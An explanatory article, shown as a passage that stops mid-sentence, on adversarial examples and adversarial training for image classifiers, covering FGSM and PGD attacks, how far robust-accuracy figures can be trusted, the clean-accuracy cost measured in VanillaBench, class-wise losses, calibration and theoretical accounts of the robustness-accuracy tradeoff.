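# The accuracy cost of adversarial training, and how far robust accuracy scores can be trusted

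## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two accuracy figures

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual measure of its quality is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that it classifies correctly. A classifier with high clean accuracy can still misclassify pictures that someone has deliberately altered in ways too small for most people to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training is a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples made against that same model. It makes the model harder to fool but usually lowers its clean accuracy somewhat.

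Researchers report the gain as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Clean accuracy can be measured with one pass over the test set, but nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for most networks of practical size. Published figures therefore come from attacking the model and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly, which can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

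### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to arithmetic that applies even to the simplest classifiers. For example, a linear classifier might label colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels as cats or dogs. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, which makes 3,072 inputs. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

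Now let an attacker move each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. On a screen that is 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. To push the score up, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but all of them add in the same direction:

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

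A picture that started with a score of −0.5, a fairly clear dog, ends at +0.46, so the model classifies it as a cat. Changing each pixel by a little over 4/255 would have been enough to flip the label.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, or about 55 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Resistance to noise is therefore poor evidence of resistance to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks they trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial ones.

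In general, the shift is εmn, where ε is the largest change to any input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n even when ε is fixed, so a classifier with enough inputs is vulnerable even if each weight is tiny. In the same paper, such an attack raised the error rate of a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, though with a much larger ε of 0.25.

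This explanation is less certain for deep networks, which are not linear. Many of them consist of a great number of linear pieces joined together, and Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that a network behaves roughly linearly around any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that the adversarial picture lay many linear pieces away from the original. The sum above shows that having many inputs is enough for adversarial examples to exist, but it does not fully explain why deep networks have them.

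### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a description of what changes the attacker may make, how large they may be and what the attacker knows about the classifier.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ, the list of changes to all the inputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed, so a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets every value in the picture change by up to 8 of 255 steps.

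Most results in this field concern a few public collections of pictures, and the budgets have become conventional. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed them for a public leaderboard of robust classifiers:

| Collection | Contents | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 colour pictures, 10 classes | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 colour pictures, 100 classes | 8/255 | 0.5 |
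| ImageNet | larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | none set |

These limits are meant to keep any allowed change from altering what the picture shows. MNIST, an older dataset of handwritten digits, can take a much larger ℓ∞ budget, usually 0.3, because nearly all its pixels are black or white.

Scores under the two norms are not comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Within that ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, which is more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

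Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, above all its gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each input. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Researchers also count transfer attacks as black-box. In these, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the real one. Access to the real network can make an attack much more effective. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran one attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in three ways. With access to the network itself, the attack left 50.0% of the test pictures correctly classified. The figure was 64.2% when the examples were built on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they were built on a copy trained in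 the ordinary way, just below the clean accuracy of 87.3%. RobustBench assumes the white-box case, in which the attacker knows everything about the model.

### Training against an attacker

A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the training loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to one, and it rises as the probability falls. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, while an attacker alters a picture to raise the loss on that picture.

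Adversarial training puts these two aims into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)}{\text{average}}\;\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights θ, and L the loss. The inner max is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to the picture that raises the loss most. The outer min is the trainer's problem of finding the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues gave the method this form in 2017, and recent work such as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still starts from it.

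The method itself is older. Before 2014, researchers had mixed adversarial examples into training data, but they found each example with a slow optimiser, too slow for regular use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

This method works like the linear example but uses the gradient in place of the weights, moving every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. They then trained a digit classifier, giving equal weight to clean pictures and FGSM pictures, which they continually regenerated against the current network. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Clean error also fell slightly, which doesn't usually happen on harder data.

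One step turned out to be too weak an opponent. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples merely learns to handle the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces, and has no resistance to an attack that takes several steps. They trained instead against projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a smaller step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

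The step size is α, and Π is the projection that brings the picture back within the budget. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255, used for instance in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose a pixel's red value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 107. It runs the current picture through the network and computes the loss from the logits. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which shows whether raising each of the picture's 3,072 values would raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and ignores its size. If the sign is positive for this red value, the attack adds 2, which makes 109. That is outside the range, so projection pulls the value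 back to 108. The next step computes a new gradient at the new picture, and if the sign is now negative, the value goes down to 106. Ten such steps are enough to move a value from one end of its range to the other.

One step of training wraps around this attack:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and run the ten PGD steps on every picture, each from a fresh random start.
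3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, with the original labels as the correct answers.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and shift the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Discard the altered pictures and draw the next batch, which PGD will attack through the updated network.

Step 4 does not obviously improve the worst case, because changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the exact worst point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst case if the function is smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst point. The support is therefore mostly experimental. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when the same team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points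 around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. This suggests that PGD usually gets close to the worst point a gradient-based search can find, but it does not rule out a worse point that such searches miss.

Adversarial training takes much more computing time than ordinary training, which runs the network forward and backward once per batch. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts the computation for T attack steps at T + 1 times that of ordinary training, or eleven times for ten steps. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the simpler rule that N steps make training about N times slower. Bartoldson and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and got a factor of nine for ten steps. A normal training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because its backward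 pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. The attack's backward passes take less, since they need gradients for the picture and not for the weights, so ten PGD steps take about as much as twenty forward passes. The group's loss function, which compares the outputs on the clean and altered pictures, brings the total to 27 forward passes, nine times the three in a normal step.

The time adversarial training took was a serious obstacle on older hardware. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), training a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps took about four days on one graphics card. To shorten this, the paper's method computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same backward pass and reuses each batch several times in a row.

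### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the bounds

Let the test set contain n pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class with the highest logit, and let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

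$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Because of the minimum in the second definition, a picture counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change in Δ. Since Δ includes "no change", robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

The minimum also makes the figure hard to compute. With a budget of 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which gives around 10^3780 possible pictures for each test picture. A linear classifier requires no search, because the signs of its weights determine the worst picture. In a typical deep network, many units switch on or off depending on the input, and each unit that can switch within the budget may double the number of linear cases to check. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with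 a single layer. In the worst cases, the running time of every known exact method grows explosively with the size of the network.

A successful attack on a picture proves that an adversarial example exists, because the altered picture is there to inspect. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, since the attack may have missed one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack lowers it. For example, the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

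An upper bound on robust accuracy can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, using only FGSM as the attack. That budget lets an attacker move every pixel by more than half its range, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier could therefore have a robust accuracy above 10%.

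Proofs work from the other side. A verification method calculates limits on how far the logits can move under any allowed change. If the correct class stays ahead even at those limits, no attack within the budget can succeed on that picture. The share of pictures that pass is the certified accuracy. A picture that fails may still be safe, because the calculated limits may be wider than the true ones, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

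$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A weak proof understates robust accuracy as badly as a weak attack overstates it. Zhang and colleagues applied three verification methods to the same MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 and got certified accuracies of 89.3%, 34.7% and 2.2%.

The two bounds can nearly meet when the attack and the proof are both good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested another MNIST classifier by Zhang and colleagues, also at a budget of 0.3. Its clean accuracy is 98.38%. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, reduced this to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

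Of the 10,000 test pictures in MNIST, the network gets 162 wrong with no attack at all. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for a further 442. The proof covers 9,332, which leaves only 64 undecided. The robust accuracy originally reported for this model was 96.38%, which was valid as an upper bound but at least 2.42 points above the true robust accuracy.

A gap this narrow is unusual. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks specifically so that proofs would succeed, which lowers clean accuracy on harder data. The highest certified accuracy among their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 was 33.1%. That network scored 34.6% under a long PGD attack, but its clean accuracy was only 46.0%. For networks without such training, the accuracy that available proofs can certify is often far below the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave these proofs out of RobustBench for that reason, and the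 robust accuracies on its leaderboard are upper bounds.

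## Measuring what adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

The cost is a simple subtraction:

$$\text{cost} = \text{clean accuracy of a standard-trained model} - \text{clean accuracy of the robust model}$$

Papers on robust classifiers usually report the robust model's accuracy on clean pictures, but not the clean accuracy of a standard-trained model, which is trained on unaltered pictures. Without that second number, a reader who learns that a robust model classifies 84% of clean pictures correctly cannot tell whether adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by two points or ten. Choosing a different standard-trained model as the baseline can also make the measured drop several times larger or smaller.

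### The VanillaBench comparison

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated how much clean accuracy 186 robust models from RobustBench lose relative to several baselines. The models fall into four tracks, each a combination of a dataset and a perturbation budget. Three of the baselines come from leaderboards on Papers with Code, a site that collects benchmark results: the best standard-trained model, the median one, and the best one as of the year the robust model appeared. For another baseline, Bunzel matched each robust model by hand to the published accuracy of the same or a similar architecture after standard training.

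The table shows how far, on average, the robust models trail each baseline in percentage points. The last column excludes matches where the architectures are similar but not identical.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Best | Same-year best | Median | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
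| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Matching robust and standard-trained models by year leaves the gap in clean accuracy almost unchanged, because standard-trained models reached their best listed accuracy early, with 99.5% on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and 91.0% on ImageNet in 2022. The gap is therefore not merely a result of standard training improving after the robust models were published.

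These averages give old and weak entries the same weight as recent ones. Among the ten most robust models in each track, the mean gap to the best standard-trained model is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 5.7 under ℓ2, but still 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. The widest gap of all, 54.8 points, is for one of Zhang and colleagues' provably robust networks, which was not adversarially trained.

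### One model against several baselines

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) made it in *MeanSparse* from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained adversarially. They added an operation that replaces small variations in the network's internal values with their average. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points, so almost all of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the earlier training.

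How large that cost is depends on the baseline. The robust model gets about 640 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong.

| Standard-trained baseline | Clean accuracy | Errors per 10,000 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best listed model | 99.50% | 50 | 5.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, VanillaBench figure | 96.0% | 400 | 2.4 |
| Stand-in for WideResNet-70-16 | 95.34% | 466 | 1.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench figure | 94.78% | 522 | 1.2 |

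WideResNet is a family of image networks. The first number in each name gives the depth in layers and the second sets the width. The robust model is a WideResNet-94-16, for which Bunzel found no published standard-trained accuracy, so the last three rows use other networks in the family.

The comparison with the best model is useful to someone who can deploy any classifier. Choosing a robust model instead lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points and produces nearly thirteen times as many errors on clean pictures. But this gap doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the best models also benefit from newer designs and much more data. Bunzel tried to remove the data advantage by filtering out models marked as using extra data. The filter seems unreliable, because the best ImageNet figure left after filtering, 91.0%, belongs to CoCa, a model trained on billions of pictures outside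 ImageNet.

Someone deciding whether to adversarially train a network they already have needs the matched comparison. Ideally this means training the same network twice on the same data, with and without the attack. Published figures are a poor substitute when the drop in clean accuracy is small, because they can differ even for the same architecture after ordinary training. The two such figures for WideResNet-28-10 in the table differ by 1.2 points.

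The median is harder to use because it depends on which models are on the leaderboard. The ImageNet list ranges from 38.1% to 91.0% and includes models that saw only one or a few labelled examples of each class. The CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries each.

### Problems with the matched figures

Of the 184 architecture matches in VanillaBench, 94 are stand-ins rather than exact matches. For WideResNet-70-16, a common choice in robustness research, Bunzel used the 95.34% clean accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Another smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, is listed at 96.0%. A well-trained WideResNet-70-16 would probably exceed 95.34%, in which case the stand-in understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Consistent with this, the average gap in clean accuracy is slightly larger among exact matches on both CIFAR-10 tracks.

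On CIFAR-100, the error instead overstates the accuracy cost and looks like a slip. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The same baseline also accounts exactly for the largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy there. VanillaBench gives WideResNet-28-10 an accuracy of 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the most robust model would trail that by only 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, though it rests on just ten models.

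The robust models and their baselines also differ in training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network behind the top entry on 500 million samples, using 300 million distinct pictures made by a generative model. If some of those pictures would also have helped a standard-trained network, the matched gap understates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the models in the main CIFAR-10 track use additional data, but the true share is probably higher, because RobustBench has listed a model trained with a million synthetic pictures as using no extra data.

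A few robust models in VanillaBench have higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines, by at most 0.4 points, but extra training data may also explain this. The largest margin appears to belong to a WideResNet-70-16 in the ℓ2 track, which had extra training data and reached 95.74% clean accuracy, compared with 95.34% for the stand-in used as its baseline. The most robust model in that track reached 95.51%, 0.17 points above the same stand-in. These results are weak evidence that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

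Some figure captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give a mean of 87.5%. The tables match the RobustBench entries, so they are the ones to use.

The ImageNet estimate is the firmest because all 30 matches are exact and 29 of the robust models used no additional data. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made a similar comparison with 11 pairs of ImageNet models and found that average clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. This eight-point gap is close to Bunzel's 8.5, although the two studies may share some models. Bunzel's estimate could still be too low for someone who would otherwise use the best available training recipe, because Bunzel took some baselines from an older recipe when a better one existed for the same networks.

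### Losses by class

An average cost of eight points can hide a loss of three points in one class and more than twenty in another. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and with PGD at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in every class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences they found:

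| Class | Clean accuracy, standard-trained | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Loss in points | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 65.7% |

Overall, the adversarially trained network had 84.5% clean accuracy and 43.6% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy fell about eight times as much for cats as for ships, and cats also gained the least robust accuracy. The standard-trained network had no robust accuracy in any class, so the last column also shows how much robust accuracy each class gained from adversarial training.

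The classes that lost the most accuracy were already the hardest. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, likewise found differences between classes in ordinarily trained models, and adversarial training tended to widen them. Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens simply because a model gets worse on average, using a simple mathematical model in which one class is more spread out than the other.

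For example, suppose each input is a single number. The easy class is normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class with mean +2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier assigns every input above a threshold to the hard class. If both classes are equally common, the threshold with the fewest errors is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

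If an attacker can move each input by up to 1 towards the other class, the best threshold is the one that would suit centres of −1 and +1, which is about +0.24. On unaltered inputs, this threshold misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 18.9% of the hard one. The average error rises from 8.5% to 10.1%, while the difference between the two classes' error rates more than doubles. The threshold moves towards the hard class because the easy class is tightly packed, so under attack a small move prevents more errors in the easy class than it adds in the hard one.

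The example shows that adversarial training can redistribute errors as well as add them. It doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 results, where even cars and ships lost some accuracy.

Whether more robust models perform more evenly across classes depends on the measure of inequality. Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by its average, and found that this ratio generally falls as models become more robust. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, studied 17 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ2 track and found what seems to be the opposite. They scored each class by how far the probability of the correct answer exceeds that of the runner-up, and the difference between the best and worst class tended to grow with the overall score. Cats scored lowest in 13 of the models and dogs in the other four.

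The two results are compatible because the second uses absolute differences. In one of the less robust models that Shah and colleagues tested, the worst class scored 0.024, about a fifth of the average of 0.126. In the model with the highest robust accuracy, the worst class scored 0.283, about three fifths of the average of 0.465. The gap between the best and worst class was larger in the more robust model (0.333 against 0.234), even though its worst class scored much higher. These scores also reflect how confident a model is, and before any adjustment for confidence, their rank correlation with the RobustBench ranking was only moderate (0.66).

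For someone judging a particular model, accuracy on the worst class is more informative than either measure of spread, because an attacker who can choose which class to attack will choose that one. *WAT* (2023) gives an example from TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness. Under twenty steps of PGD, a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES kept 46% accuracy on average but only 23% on its worst class.

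Accuracy differences between classes are harder to measure on datasets with many classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class, so chance can easily shift the measured accuracy of one class by five points. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) therefore uses the average accuracy of the worst tenth of classes on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues found a small but statistically significant fall in their measure of class balance, from 0.80 to 0.78. Giving more weight to the weak classes during training can narrow the differences.

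### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Clean accuracy measures only whether the top class is correct, but many systems also use the probability the model assigns to that class. A system might send every prediction with less than 80% confidence to a person for review. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

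Croce and colleagues measured calibration error on CIFAR-10 for robust models published up to 2021. It averaged 21% for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks and reached 70% for one of them, compared with 4% for a standard-trained model. Most of the robust models were underconfident. For example, a model with an error of 21% could be right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 64%. The review system above would then send people many pictures that the model had classified correctly.

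Much of this is easy to repair with temperature rescaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen to minimise the calibration error. A number below one makes the model more confident without changing which class comes first, so clean accuracy stays the same. Rescaling removed most of the difference between robust and standard-trained models. Models trained against ℓ2 attacks also tended to be underconfident, but one had a calibration error of only 1.4% before rescaling, lower than the standard-trained model's 3.7%.

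Evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Hesse and colleagues found a slightly higher calibration error after adversarial training, but they compared only 11 pairs of models, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial training improved calibration.

Low confidence can also signal that an input belongs to none of the classes a model was trained to recognise. To test this, Croce and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 models pictures from CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and images of textures, and checked how well confidence separated them from CIFAR-10 pictures. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks did worse than standard-trained ones. Extra training data improved detection in standard-trained models but did not help robust ones similarly. Models trained against ℓ2 attacks did about as well as standard-trained models, and one did better because its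 training also penalised high confidence on unfamiliar pictures.

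## Why robust training lowers clean accuracy, and whether it must

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. One explanation is that an attacker can reverse some of the patterns that best predict the class, which would make the cost permanent. The cost would not be permanent under the other two explanations. One is that training sets are too small for a classifier to learn robustness well. The other is that current training methods fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and that better methods would find one.

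### A conflict in the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

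Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, giving it the distribution of the other class. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

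Tsipras and colleagues proved that this limits every classifier, whatever its design. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ here stands for a share of errors and not a perturbation, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof considers only the attack just described. The weak features follow the distribution of the true class on clean inputs and that of the wrong class under attack. Let u be the probability that the classifier predicts a different class from the one whose distribution the weak features follow, given that the strong feature agrees with that class. Let v be the same probability given that the strong feature disagrees with it.

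On clean inputs, the strong feature agrees with the weak ones with probability p, and answering against the weak features is always an error. So

$$\text{clean error} = pu + (1-p)v \le \delta$$

Under attack, answering against the weak features is always correct. The strong feature still equals y with probability p, so it now disagrees with the weak ones with probability p:

$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = (1-p)u + pv$$

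Since p is at least 1/2, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). Therefore

$$(1-p)u + pv \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pu + (1-p)v\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under one particular attack, so the bound follows.

The 19% bound follows from how often the strong and weak features disagree. They disagree on 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. The attack makes the features disagree on 95% of inputs, and following the strong feature in a fifth of those gives at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound rises quickly as clean accuracy falls, reaching 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

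More training data would not help, because the proof covers even a classifier based on perfect knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. On data drawn from overlapping normal distributions, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case. The loss remains because the best way to separate the classes under attack differs from the best way without an attack.

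How well the Tsipras model describes real pictures depends on whether attacks change the true class. In the model, an attacked input with label +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1. Almost every clean input with that combination has the label −1, so even a perfect observer would mislabel the attacked input. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) distinguishes "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which do not. Liu also warns that mixing up definitions of robustness can produce claims that only seem to contradict each other.

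A picture of a dog usually still looks like a dog after an attack within the common budgets. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, conclude from this that people are already accurate and robust classifiers of such pictures. Against this argument, Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use patterns that people ignore.

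### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looked for such patterns in real pictures. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. In the example above, the strong feature has an average of 0.90 without an attack and 0.84 with one. Each weak feature's average falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but not robustly useful.

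To test whether fragile features matter in CIFAR-10, they built a training set with labels that look wrong to people:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class at random, such as cat.
2. Alter the picture slightly until a standard-trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Add the altered picture to the new training set with the label "cat".

They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the small perturbations, and what it learned helped it classify unaltered pictures.

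A little of that accuracy could have come from visible features, since the perturbations might slightly strengthen the visible signs of the target class. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment in which every class had a fixed target. All dogs, for example, were labeled "cats". A network that learned from visible shapes would then classify real dogs as cats and do badly on the test. The network trained on this data still reached 43.7% test accuracy.

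They also ran the reverse experiment, building training pictures that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. To make each one, they adjusted an unrelated picture until that network's last internal layer responded as it did to a chosen training picture. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robust accuracy. When they built the pictures with a standard-trained network instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

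Fragile features therefore exist in real data, and networks use them under standard training. Adversarial training discourages this, which lowers clean accuracy if the remaining features are insufficient to classify the data as accurately. The experiments do not show that the remaining features are insufficient. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

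Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of network weights. Removing such a blind spot takes no useful information from the network, so it gives no reason to expect lower clean accuracy.

### How much data robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. In the paper's problem, each input has d components. Inputs from one class are normally distributed around an unknown centre θ, and inputs from the other around −θ, with standard deviation σ in every component. The learner flips the sign of examples from the second class, averages all the examples to get an estimate w of θ, and classifies a new input x by the sign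 of w·x.

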